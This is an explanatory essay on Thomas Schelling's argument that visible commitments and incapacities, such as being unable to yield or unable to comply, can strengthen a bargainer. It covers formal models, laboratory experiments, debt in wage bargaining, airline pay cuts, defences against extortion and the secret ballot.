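# Schelling's argument that incapacity can strengthen a bargainer, and what it means for AI agents unable to threaten

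## What did Schelling argue about weakness in bargaining?

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who studied how people, firms and governments bargain when their interests partly agree and partly conflict. His best-known claim is that a bargainer can gain by losing an option, as long as the other side knows it is gone. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) presented this as a paradox, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence, extortion, traffic and the discipline of small children. When he shared the 2005 Nobel memorial prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited him, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005*, with showing that a party can strengthen its position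 by openly worsening its own options.

Money, strength and cleverness often help a negotiator, but Schelling argued that they do not always help, and that the phrase "bargaining power" hides the exceptions. A government too disorganised to collect taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse to a self-sufficient one. A man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

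The idea came out of ordinary negotiation rather than war. Schelling recalled in 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he hit on it as a graduate student while reading reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding treatise on game theory. He then spent five years in Europe and Washington, negotiating over foreign aid and military matters for the US government, and saw the idea at work continually. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) also traces the essay to aid talks between allies. Schelling turned to military strategy in earnest only after a summer at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, in 1957. Fontaine thinks this order matters because allies expect to settle things by negotiating and enemies may not.

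### Bargaining over who gets what

Schelling wrote about *distributional* bargaining, in which more for one party means less for the other. For example, when two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for only one, somebody has to back up. He set aside the search for changes that suit both sides, as when an insurer saves money and pleases a client by paying cash instead of repairing the car.

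His main example is the sale of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. Schelling does not give the seller's lowest acceptable price, so suppose it is $15,000. The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, which here means any price between those two figures. The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if they reach no deal. Here, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. In other disputes, the disagreement point can be worse than where the parties started. If wage talks end in a strike, for example, the firm loses output and the workers lose pay.

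Logic alone does not settle the price within this range. The buyer would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house, and the seller would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Whatever price they consider, at least one of them would have accepted something worse, and the other knows it. As Schelling put it, "There is no resting place." Economists had recognised this problem long before him, and in 1950 the mathematician John Nash had proposed a way to solve it by working out what two highly rational bargainers with full knowledge of each other would agree on. Schelling looked for the answer in the tactics that negotiators use.

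### The house sale

If the buyer simply declares that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, the seller has no reason to believe him, because the seller knows it is worth more than that to him. Schelling advises the buyer to make the statement true, since true statements are easier to prove than false ones. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, one way is to move the business, so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him. But this is unprofitable, because he would then gain nothing by buying the house at that price.

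The better way is for the buyer to make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Before the bet, buying at a price *P* gave him a gain of $20,000 − *P*, so he would have agreed to pay $19,000 and gained $1,000. After the bet, his gain at any price above $16,000 is $15,000 − *P*, which is always a loss. He would lose $4,000 by buying at $19,000, but at exactly $16,000 he forfeits nothing and still gains $4,000.

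The seller can work out that a buyer who would lose $2,000 by paying $17,000 will leave instead. That leaves the seller with a choice between $16,000 and an unsold house. Since $16,000 is better, the seller accepts, and the buyer never pays the forfeit. The forfeit has to be large enough, though. With a forfeit of $3,000, the buyer would still have been willing to pay up to $17,000, and a seller who knew this could have asked for nearly that much. To keep the price at $16,000, the forfeit has to cancel the whole $4,000 that the buyer would gain at that price.

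The buyer has made a *commitment*, a visible and irreversible step that makes a later choice impossible or too damaging, so that others can rely on his not making it. The seller has to know about the bet, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The bet also has to be irreversible, because otherwise the seller will wait for the buyer to cancel it.

Schelling noticed a flaw in his own example. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the buyer won't do, so the claim is worth almost nothing. The seller can therefore offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. If the third party agrees, the seller can again bargain for a higher price. A buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that the seller could not afford to bring them all together. In a footnote on a similar arrangement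 between two firms, Schelling imagined institutions that would hold such claims as a business and would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

The tactic can also fail in other ways. An angry seller may keep the house out of spite. More seriously, the seller may have already committed to accepting no less than $19,000. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), stressed that when both parties make irreversible and incompatible commitments, they may reach no agreement even though many agreements would have suited them both. Schelling also admitted that his bet was artificial and that there is no simple, universal way to make commitments. Except in an imagined society where the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, who can commit, and how, depends on actual laws and institutions. The house sale shows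 that a commitment would help a buyer who could make one, but not how often buyers can.

### Threats and promises

A *threat* fixes how a bargainer will react, whereas the buyer's bet fixes what he will do. The threatener commits to harming another party if that party does not comply, even though carrying out the harm would also hurt the threatener. For example, a driver might vow to ram any car that does not give way, or a union might vow to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour.

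A threat commits the speaker to doing something he would rather not do. If he would want to do it anyway, Schelling preferred to call it a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because when the moment comes he would rather not. The trespasser knows that, so the householder must arrange to have no choice, or appear to have none. He never has to carry out the threat if it works, but if it fails, he is bound to do something that hurts both sides and no longer serves any purpose.

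A *promise* is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can rely on it or release the promiser from it. Schelling's example is the right to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of a corporation. If nobody could sue a company, it could not borrow, because no lender could enforce repayment. The buyer's bet differs from a promise in that it binds him only because the seller cannot release him from it.

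### Commitment as a loss of payoffs

In the fifth chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling defined commitments, threats and promises in the same way, as moves in which a player "selectively reduces — visibly and irreversibly — some of his own payoffs". Daniel Ellsberg, then lecturing on coercion and blackmail, independently reached the same definition.

Schelling worked through this argument using a small two-player game. Row chooses between rows i and ii, and Column chooses between columns I and II. Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

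| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays i** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Row plays ii** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Column moves first, so Column has to anticipate Row's reply. If Column plays I, Row can get 2 from row i or 0 from row ii, so Row chooses row i and Column gets 5. If Column plays II, Row can get 1 from row i or 5 from row ii, so Row chooses row ii and Column gets 2. Column therefore plays I, and the game ends with 5 for Column and 2 for Row.

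Now suppose that before Column moves, Row can subtract 5 from both of its own payoffs in row i, perhaps by signing a contract with a penalty clause.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays i** | −3, 5 | −4, 0 |
| **Row plays ii** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Row will now answer either column with row ii, since 0 beats −3 and 5 beats −4. Column foresees this and plays II, which brings Column 2, where I would bring only 1. Row ends with 5, a gain of 3, even though every change to the table reduced Row's payoffs. As with the forfeit on the house, the penalty has to be big enough, which here means more than 2. If it were only 1, Row would still prefer row i after column I, by 1 to 0, so Column would play I as before and Row would get 1 instead of 2.

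It follows, Schelling argued, that Row would have won without making a move if the table had shown the lower numbers from the start. The advantage depends on what Row can be expected to do, so a player who lacks row i because of law, poverty or accident is in as strong a position as one who deliberately lowered their own payoff from choosing it.

An incapacity helps Row only if it removes the right option and is a *visible incapacity*, meaning one that the other side knows about before acting. In the same table, if Row loses row ii instead of row i, Column plays I because Row must then answer with row i. Row still gets 2, but can no longer get 5. If Row loses row i without Column knowing, Column plays I, expecting Row to answer with row i, but Row can only play row ii. Row then gets 0 and Column gets 1, which is worse for both of them than the original outcome.

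### What game theorists took from it

Tables like these can mislead because they leave out who moves when and who knows what. When Schelling wrote the same small game as a single table that allowed for Row's possible commitments, it grew to twelve rows and eight columns. He remarked that one can learn nothing from games already reduced to that form about the tactics that went into them.

Roger Myerson, a game theorist, thinks this emphasis on timing and commitment changed the field. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, calls the book a masterpiece and ranks it among the most important and influential in the history of social science. He wrote the article for a conference in Schelling's honour, so some warmth is to be expected, but he also gives evidence. In the 1950s most game theorists studied coalitions and assumed that players could make binding agreements.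 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did most to turn the field towards players who cannot count on such agreements, both responded to Schelling in print in the early 1960s. In a joint book of 1988 they credited him with first pointing out how much depends on "an ability or inability to make firm commitments". Nash's own work on such games had appeared a decade before they took up the subject, and Myerson argues that Schelling links his work to theirs.

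Myerson also explains why credibility is hard. People make threats and promises to influence what the other side does first. Once the other side has acted, there is usually no reason left to keep one's word, and the other side can foresee this. Courts only partly solve the problem, because something must commit the judges and officials to doing their duty. Myerson's own answer is reputation. Suppose two people can each gain 20 by cheating today, and will deal with each other again tomorrow, on good terms worth 50 to each or bad terms worth 20. If cheating leads to bad terms, the cheat gains 20 today and loses 30 tomorrow. Each can then believe the other's promise without a court, provided neither discounts tomorrow too heavily.

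A bargainer who truly lacks an option has less need of all this, because he has no temptation to resist and the other side only needs to know that the option is missing. Schelling made this point in 1956, when he wrote that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man.

### Incapacities as a defence against extortion

In the first chapter of the book, Schelling writes that a person might escape extortion by drugging his brain, conspicuously isolating himself in a remote place, having his assets legally impounded, or breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. Schelling treats these as impairments of rationality. He sees nothing mysterious in this, because being rational in practice depends on ordinary things such as a hearing aid and a reliable postal service.

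Impounded assets and a broken hand make a victim *unable to comply*, meaning that he lacks the power to do what a threatener demands or to prove that he has done it. He cannot hand over the money the extortionist wants. Isolation and drugs prevent compliance too, because a person cannot meet a demand he never hears or cannot understand. Schelling also describes the secret ballot, which leaves voters unable to comply because they cannot prove how they voted. Impounding assets can produce a different incapacity as well. If a court freezes all but $1,000 of a man's money, he can still pay an extortionist, but no more than $1,000. He is *unable to yield*, meaning that he lacks the power to accept terms worse than a fixed limit. Schelling's clearer examples of inability to yield, in the same chapter, are the negotiator who has no authority to make concessions and the army that has burned the bridges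 behind it.

Being unable to yield helps someone who wants a deal on good terms. It shifts the outcome in their favor within the bargaining range, but if their fixed limit lies outside that range, there is no deal. Someone who would rather not hear from the other side at all benefits instead from being unable to comply, because that removes the reason for threatening them.

Schelling ended the 1956 essay with an abstract case that shows the second mechanism. One player, North, wants to leave the status quo for an outcome he prefers. The other, East, stops him by threatening a step that would hurt them both. The threat works because North prefers the status quo to that harm. If the status quo were so bad for North that he preferred the harm, the threat would not work. East would not make it, and North would move to the outcome he wanted. North would thus gain from a change that made complying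 worse for him. This protection must be in place, and known, before the threatener makes a commitment. Schelling remarked that it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat that somebody is already bound to carry out.

### When the missing ability is the ability to commit

The argument so far is that the power to bind oneself is a strength, and that some incapacities help because they bind a bargainer automatically. This makes it hard to see how an *inability to commit* could ever be an advantage, since a buyer who cannot make the bet pays more for the house and a company that nobody can sue gets no loan.

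Yet Schelling noted in a footnote that being unable to make an enforceable promise may protect a person from extortion, just as being unable to do the thing demanded may. In an example from the book, a robber holds up a rich man who has no cash on him. The victim would promise to pay tomorrow, but the robber knows he will have no reason to keep his word once he is free. Unless the robber can take a hostage, he gets nothing. If the rich man could bind himself to pay, it would be worth robbing him even when he had no cash.

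The essay also gives a more exact case, in which Schelling says outright that the ability to commit is a disadvantage. North and East have two matters to settle, one on which their interests conflict and one on which they agree. East can threaten to spoil the shared matter, harming them both, unless North gives way on the disputed one. Suppose the shared matter comes up first. If North cannot bind himself, the threat is useless. He may say that he will give way later, but by then the shared matter will be closed and East will have lost his leverage. If North can bind himself, East can demand that he do so at once, and North will have to give in.

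Even in this example, the ability to bind himself is not always a disadvantage for North. If he can commit to standing firm on the disputed matter before East has made any threat, he is safe. The ability exposes him if East gets the chance to make him use it before he has used it for his own purpose.

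## Why can a negotiator who cannot give way get a better deal?

A negotiator who cannot yield can gain because any further concession has to come from the other side. Schelling gave the example of an agent authorised by a board of directors to pay at most $16,000. The directors cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot exceed the limit, and the seller knows all this.

In ordinary bargaining, each side holds out because it thinks the other may concede first. But the agent cannot go beyond his limit, so the seller gains nothing by waiting. As in the house sale, the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale, even if the agent himself thinks the limit is foolish.

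Schelling compared this with the "last clear chance", a doctrine in accident law. Two drivers heading for a collision may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. If one driver is going too fast to stop and the second sees this, the second has to give way. Congress puts the President in the second driver's position when it attaches an extra provision to a bill at the end of a session. The President has to sign the whole bill or lose it, because there is no time left to ask for a different one.

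### Union members and legislatures

The board in this example is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation the agent acts for. Negotiators can also use the people they represent to create a limit. Suppose a union wants $2 an hour and expects the company to offer $1.60. Before the talks, its leaders tell the members that the company can afford $2, and perhaps even that a negotiator who brings back much less must be incompetent. The leaders then cannot accept $1.60 without losing control of the members or losing their posts. The company faces a strike that the leaders have given up the power to prevent.

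This limit is less binding than the board's. An agent without authority cannot sign at $17,000, but a union leader can sign at $1.90 and hope the members forgive him. Schelling acknowledged that in such cases neither side knows exactly how strong the commitment is.

His third case is a government negotiating over tariffs or foreign aid. If the American executive is free to make the best deal it can, its partners may hold out because they believe it would rather concede than end the talks. They have no reason to hold out if a law fixes the executive's position and Congress will clearly not meet in time to change the law.

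In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a *two-level game*, in which leaders bargain with other countries and must also win approval at home. Political scientists came to call the idea that domestic constraints help a negotiator abroad the "Schelling conjecture". Such constraints can increase a country's share, but they can also prevent a deal. Suppose two countries are dividing gains of 100, and the second country's legislature will reject any treaty that gives it less than 30. If the first country's legislature insists on at least 60, its negotiator will get between 60 and 70. If it insists on 75, no treaty can pass in both countries.

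Diplomatic history can't easily show how often this tactic works. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator used it deliberately, by intuition or by accident. A government with a hostile legislature may also differ from other governments in many ways that affect the treaties it signs. Laboratory experiments and studies of firms allow cleaner comparisons.

### How a limit can fail

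Like the buyer's bet, a limit has to be visible to work, and the other side can sometimes prevent that. A union leader who stakes his reputation on getting $2 an hour needs the members to learn both what he demanded and what he accepted. The company can weaken his position by insisting on secret talks, or by offering fringe benefits that nobody can convert exactly into an hourly wage. The leader can then accept less than $2 without visibly breaking his word, and because the company knows this, his commitment is weaker from the start.

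A limit that the other side can see may still come too late. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by post and whose offers become binding when signed. While one person's letter is on its way, the other may sign an incompatible offer, and then there is no sale. Someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage here, because nothing the other person writes can stop him from committing himself. The other person therefore has to avoid signing an incompatible offer.

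A negotiator can also set the limit too high. If the company would rather close the plant than pay more than $1.80, a union that cannot accept less than $2 gets a strike or a closure. The best limit for the union is just below the most the company would pay, but the union usually has to guess that amount.

Finally, somebody can usually lift the limit, as the holder of the buyer's bet could. A seller who can telephone the directors will bargain with them instead. A principal who sends an agent with fixed instructions therefore has to stay out of reach until the talks are over.

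### When do commitments lead to breakdown?

Economists have built formal models to work out which of these failures follow from the logic of the situation. Vincent Crawford published the first in 1982. In his model, two bargainers each announce a demand. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each bargainer decides whether to stick to their demand or back down and take a penalty. Neither knows the penalties when making demands, and each learns only their own before deciding whether to back down. The penalty is the same for a small concession as for a large one.

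Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarises Crawford's result that bargainers can fail to agree, and that when heavy penalties for backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of this. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone.) If the penalty for backing down is usually small, an aggressive demand risks little, so both sides have reason to make one. Occasionally both then face penalties too heavy for either to retreat.

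Abhinay Muthoo changed two of these assumptions in 1996. In his model, both sides know from the start what penalty each faces for backing down, and the penalty grows the further a bargainer retreats. Dutta (2012) explains in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* that these bargainers always reach agreement, and that the one whose penalty rises faster gets the larger share. Breakdown in Crawford's model thus comes from uncertainty about how firmly each side has committed, since bargainers who know this choose compatible demands.

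Dutta's own model keeps Muthoo's assumption that the costs of backing down are known, but gives the two sides only one chance to back down. It shows why a greedy demand can backfire. Suppose a union and a firm have $100 to divide, get nothing if they disagree, and each lose $1 for every dollar they retreat from their demand. If the union demands $80, the firm can answer by demanding $45, which makes the total $25 too high. The union's demand leaves the firm only $20 if it backs down, and backing down would cost it $25, so the firm prefers no deal. The union would get $55 and lose $25 by backing down, which still leaves it $30, so it backs down and the firm gets $45 instead of $20.

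A demand of $60 does not have this weakness. The firm would prefer no deal to backing down only if it had asked for more than $80, and in that case the union would prefer no deal too. With these penalties, Dutta's formula gives each side between a third and two-thirds of the money. If the union's penalty rises to $3 per dollar while the firm's stays at $1, the union is less able to yield and its share rises to between 60% and 80%.

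Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2008. In their model, bargainers can try to commit themselves before the talks, at a small cost, and an attempt may fail. Each side then tries to claim everything. Pei (2025) explains the reasoning in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. Nobody pays to commit to a share they could expect by staying flexible, so anyone who commits demands more, and two commitments are always incompatible.

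A bargainer dividing $100 could commit to demanding $80, or could gamble by committing to the full $100 four times in five and otherwise staying flexible. Against a flexible opponent, the gamble's $100 claims bring in $80 on average, and the bargainer also keeps whatever they get when flexible. Against a committed opponent, demanding $80 brings nothing, while the gamble may bring something when the bargainer stays flexible. The gamble is therefore better for anyone who values each dollar equally, and the same reasoning rules out every demand for less than $100. If each side's attempt to commit succeeds half the time, both succeed in a quarter of negotiations, and those negotiations end without a deal.

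*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that this conclusion applies when the parties can attempt commitments only before the talks and cannot be sure that the attempts will succeed. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) instead let commitments last for an uncertain time and let bargainers renew them, which leads to a war of attrition and late agreement. When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule also matters. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everybody has to agree, because each member can hold out for more. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can do without a member who asks for too much.

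In Pei's own model, parties who bargain repeatedly can mostly avoid clashing commitments. In each period, two players divide a good, and each either stays flexible or gives up a small amount to commit to a demand of at least half. If their commitments clash, that period's good is lost. If both stay flexible, they repeat the division from the last period without a clash, so a bad deal can carry over into later periods. Pei proves that when players are patient and the loss from committing is small, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. A player who stays flexible avoids that loss but risks a bad precedent that could last for many periods, so both have a reason to insist on half. The model also has wasteful equilibria, and it does not determine which ones real bargainers would reach.

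### Commitments in the laboratory

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), Chlaß and Miettinen tested these ideas on 288 students in Jena, Germany. In each round, a proposer offered a division of 12 euros and a responder set the lowest share they would accept. If the offer fell short, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. Each participant played 16 rounds, always with a new partner.

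The game had three versions. In the ordinary one, the proposer made the offer without seeing the responder's minimum. In the second, the responder's minimum was binding and the proposer saw it first. Comparing these two versions directly tests the effect of whether the proposer could see the minimum, because responders could refuse low offers in both. In the third, both players could commit themselves at the same time, without knowing the other's choice.

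Purely selfish responders in the second version should demand 10 euros, since the proposer would rather accept the remaining 2 than refuse and get the same, but none did. Their binding minimums averaged about 6.4 euros, close to an equal split. Visible minimums still helped responders, who by the last round were earning about 2.3 euros more than those in the ordinary game.

But the proposers did not earn noticeably less than in the ordinary game. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed, since agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely by the end. The commitment seems to have helped mostly because proposers knew what offer would succeed. Schelling's buyer and agent gain entirely at the seller's expense, so this is only partly the effect he described.

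The warnings about stalemate did not hold in the third version. A proposer does best there by waiting to see what the responder has committed to, but proposers committed themselves anyway. By the final rounds, nearly all players in both roles demanded 5 or 6 euros, and almost every pair reached a deal. Chlaß and Miettinen think players were returning fair treatment and cared about having equal opportunities. The setting also made coordination easy, with advantages that a government with one chance at a treaty lacks: commitments never failed, an equal split was the obvious choice, and players had many rounds in which to learn.

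People also use the tactic less than would benefit them. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose a minimum and the penalty they would suffer for accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make the minimum fully credible, even though proposers offered more to those who did.

A negotiator can also commit by sending an agent. In a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, players could bargain through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. Whichever side sent a delegate benefited. These delegates are the closest laboratory counterpart to Schelling's agent, although they had incentives to hold firm rather than orders they could not disobey.

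### Debt as a limit on wages

Borrowing can limit how much a company is able to pay its workers. If the company earns $100 million before wages and owes lenders $40 million, it cannot pay more than $60 million in wages without defaulting. A union that wants the company to survive has to bargain over the $60 million.

Lacking such a limit hurt the airline Delta. *Capital Structure as a Strategic Variable* (Matsa, 2009) reports that Delta got through the slump after the attacks of September 11, 2001 by building up cash. The cash reduced the pressure to cut costs and weakened Delta's position with its workers. By 2004 Delta was in severe financial distress and far behind the other big carriers in restructuring.

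Matsa asked whether companies borrow more when they face strong unions. Among mostly manufacturing firms from the 1970s to the 1990s, the ratio of debt to firm value was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points higher for every additional 10% of employees covered by collective bargaining. But unions tend to organise in established, profitable firms, which can borrow more anyway, so Matsa also studied changes in state law that weakened unions. In the 1950s, some states passed right-to-work laws, which stopped unions from requiring all workers to pay dues. Firms in those states with concentrated labour markets then reduced their debt ratios by up to half, relative to similar firms elsewhere. Changes in labour law had no such effect in industries with few union members, which suggests that firms had borrowed to strengthen their position in bargaining.

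But other studies, by David Lee and Alexandre Mas (2012) and by Martin Schmalz (2015), cited in Qiu's *Debt Structure as a Strategic Bargaining Tool* (2023), found that firms do not, on average, take on more debt after their workers vote to unionise. Qiu's explanation involves Schelling's problem of the third party who can be bought off. A few banks can meet and agree to accept less, so a union has little reason to believe that a company with bank loans is at its limit. Bonds are harder to renegotiate because many people hold them, and under an American law of 1939 every holder must consent before the company can change the interest, principal or repayment date.

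Qiu compared companies where unions narrowly won workplace elections with companies where they narrowly lost. Such close results are nearly random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Three years later, the companies where unions won had more public debt, by 4.9% of their assets, and less bank debt, by 5.5%. Total debt hardly changed, which would explain why earlier studies found no effect. New bank loans also had about 2.7 more lenders. The shift was smaller where employees owned more of the company's shares through their pensions, and so had less reason to fight management over wages.

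These studies show only that managers behave as if debt helped them. There is less evidence on whether it does. Towner (2020) found in *Debt and Bargaining Outcomes* that American hospitals with more debt negotiated higher prices from insurers for two standard procedures, especially if the hospitals were in a weak bargaining position. Myers and Saretto found in *Does capital structure affect the behavior of nonfinancial stakeholders* that unions strike less often when a company has high debt.

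Heavy debt also has a drawback in bargaining, because a company that must pay its lenders every month may not survive a long strike. Avenancio Leon, Piccolo and Pinto (2023), in *Resilience in Collective Bargaining*, found that firms adjust their ability to withstand a dispute when the strength of unions changes. According to Qiu, they do this by borrowing for longer periods when unions grow stronger, although he found no such change in his own sample. A union may press harder against a company that cannot hold out, even if it also cannot pay much.

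### What happened to airline wages

In *Negotiating with Labor under Financial Distress*, Benmelech, Bergman and Enriquez studied wages at American airlines from 1992 to 2006. They found that struggling airlines won wage cuts of 9.3% to 11.2%, relative to their peers, from employees who had underfunded pension plans and earned too much for the federal pension insurer to replace everything they would lose if the airline defaulted.

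Delta's pilots belonged to this group. In April 2003 Delta asked them for a 22% pay cut, but its finances were still much stronger than those of American and United, and the pilots did not agree. As Delta's position worsened, its demands grew, and in November 2004 the pilots accepted a 32.5% cut in return for stock options and a share of profits. Delta's other employees, whose pensions the insurer mostly covered, took a 10% cut. After Delta filed for bankruptcy in 2005, the pilots gave up another 14%, and Delta ended their pension plan anyway.

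Delta could not pay, but its failure would also have cost the pilots billions of dollars in pensions. That made the disagreement point worse for them whatever Delta could afford. Benmelech and colleagues tried to separate the effect of pensions from that of high pay by looking at equally well-paid groups at airlines without such pension plans. Those groups did not accept wage cuts. Workers in this industry therefore seem to have given way mainly because they had so much to lose if the company failed, and much less because it could not pay more.

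## Why can a person who cannot comply be safer from threats?

Unlike the airlines, which wanted a deal with their pilots, the target of an extortionist would rather make no deal at all. The target is safer if the extortionist can see that he is unable to comply, because the extortionist profits only from compliance.

### When does a threat pay?

Suppose a threatener loses *c* by making a threat, whether or not it works, and gains *R* if the victim complies. If the chance of compliance is *q*, his expected net gain is *qR* − *c*, so the threat is worth making only if *q* is greater than *c*/*R*. With a loss of 10 and a gain of 100, the threshold is 10%. If the victim certainly cannot comply, *q* is zero and the threatener loses 10.

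Often the main cost is carrying out the threat, which the threatener has to do only if the victim refuses. His expected gain is then *qR* − (1 − *q*)*c*, and the threshold drops to *c*/(*R* + *c*), or about 9% with the same figures. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to make threats less attractive, Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. If she has to press it whenever Bob refuses, the threat is worth making only if the chance that he pays is more than one in three. The $10,000 affects this calculation only by making Bob more willing to pay, which doesn't help Alice if he has no money he can send.

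Suppose, using the first figures, that 80 of every 100 possible victims cannot comply, the other 20 will, and the threatener cannot tell them apart. A hundred threats cost him 1,000 and bring in 2,000, so he keeps making them, and 80 people suffer harm they could not avoid. The threats would stop being profitable only if at least 90 in 100 victims could not comply.

If the 80 could show that they cannot comply, the threatener would leave them alone. He would gain too, since he would spend only 200 to collect the same 2,000. But this openness can hurt those who are able to pay. If 95 in 100 cannot comply and nobody knows who they are, threats are unprofitable and the remaining five are safe as well. Once the 95 can prove their incapacity, the threatener knows whom to threaten. Schelling noted that a kidnapper cannot operate properly if he cannot tell the rich from the poor in advance.

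### Locks, grades and traffic tickets

Schelling's 1956 essay lists several everyday arrangements that stop people from doing what a threatener wants. Bank vaults have time locks, and some trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. Instructors at Yale, where Schelling taught, could not change a grade once they had recorded it. Traffic police carried numbered tickets that they could not erase, so an officer who wrote down the car's number before speaking to the driver could not then cancel the ticket.

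The sign on the truck matters as much as the lock, because without it a robber might pull out a gun before learning that the driver cannot open the doors. The lock protects the driver only against demands to open the truck, so a robber who wants the driver's wallet can still threaten him.

An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Like a modern ban on paying ransom, the law penalized compliance without making it impossible.

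### Staying out of reach

A racketeer cannot sell protection to a shopkeeper he cannot find, and a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot contact the family. Schelling suggested a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, requiring the immediate confinement of a kidnapped person's friends and relatives. He also thought that rotating police officers, or pairing them at random, protects them from threats and limits bribery.

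A gang cannot make a witness in custody give the testimony it wants if it cannot tell him what to say, even if he guesses that it will punish the wrong testimony. Governments can use the same defence in trade talks. Suppose two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's delegates have no authority to discuss other goods, the first country has to save that threat for another occasion.

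Schelling applied this to riots too. Troops from elsewhere are harder to intimidate than local police, who can understand the rioters' hints and have to live among them afterwards. He pointed to Detroit in 1943, where state troops ended a race riot that the local police had failed to control, although troops also have other advantages over police. He added that the soldiers should visibly ignore the crowd, catching no one's eye and acting as if they could not tell one rioter from another. A rioter who wrongly believes that a soldier has understood his threat may commit himself to it and then have to carry it out, which hurts them both.

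In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, a woman loses this protection by coming forward. Angelo, who is governing in the Duke's place, holds her brother under sentence of death. When she pleads for her brother's life, Angelo offers to spare the brother if she will sleep with him. She refuses, and he threatens to torture her brother unless she gives in. Angelo gains nothing from the torture itself, so he had no reason to use it until there was someone he could threaten with it. Schelling concluded that the sister would have done better never to have made herself known. But her brother was going to die anyway, and staying out of reach blocks pleas and offers as well as threats, so she would have given up the chance to save him.

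### The secret ballot

Suppose a landlord tells his tenants to vote for his party or lose their farms. If voting is open, he can watch them vote and evict those who disobey. If it is secret, he can only guess how they voted. He may still evict tenants he suspects, but how a tenant votes doesn't affect his chance of eviction, so the threat gives him no reason to change his vote. The landlord also loses a tenant with each eviction and gains no votes.

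Schelling stressed that ballot secrecy must be mandatory. If tenants merely had a right to vote in private, the landlord could order them to waive it and treat anyone who refused as having voted the wrong way. A tenant is safe only if he cannot prove how he voted, even if he wants to. The Carter Center, which observes elections, quotes a standard under which voters must respect secrecy themselves and officials must disqualify any ballot whose content a voter has disclosed. Under that rule, a tenant who showed his ballot to the landlord would invalidate his vote.

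The secret ballot also stops the voter from selling his vote. Someone offering $50 cannot check how the vote was cast, so a poor voter who would gladly take the money loses the sale. But if the voter could deliver his vote for $50, somebody could also frighten him into delivering it for nothing. Schelling observed that the threatened violence could be of any size, because a frightening enough threat never has to be carried out. A buyer willing to use threats would therefore have little reason to pay.

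Secret voting did weaken landlords in Chile. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2006) explain that landlords often pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, because effort is hard to observe and the fear of losing a good job discourages slacking. The same fear lets a landlord control his workers' votes cheaply, provided he can see how they vote. Before Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, right-wing parties did much better in districts with a larger share of *inquilinos*, permanent workers on the large estates, among the voters. After the reform, their support fell most in those districts, and the difference disappeared. A national swing to the left would not by itself have closed the gap, though a swing among estate workers for other reasons could have. Bengtsson (2024) describes a later study in which Baland and Robinson tracked weekly land prices from 1956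 to 1960. Prices fell especially sharply after the reform in regions with more *inquilinos*, as one would expect if buyers had been paying partly for the votes that came with an estate.

A legally secret ballot does not protect voters from threats if others can control or discover how they vote. Baland and Robinson cite historians who found that in nineteenth-century Germany voters had to get their ballots from the candidates or their agents, so a poor man often had no way to vote against the squire. In France before 1913, ballots often differed slightly in thickness, colour or size, and election officials could work out how people had voted and tell their landlords or employers.

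Postal voting can make it possible again for voters to prove how they voted. In the University of Rochester's *Should secret voting be mandatory?*, the political scientists James Johnson and Susan Orr imagine an employer who offers to witness a worker's ballot and post it, and a landlord who sends someone to collect the ballot with the rent and asks that the envelope be left unsealed. Photographing a ballot creates the same kind of proof. Johnson and Orr acknowledged in 2020 that no academic study had yet looked for such pressure in the American states that had adopted postal voting.

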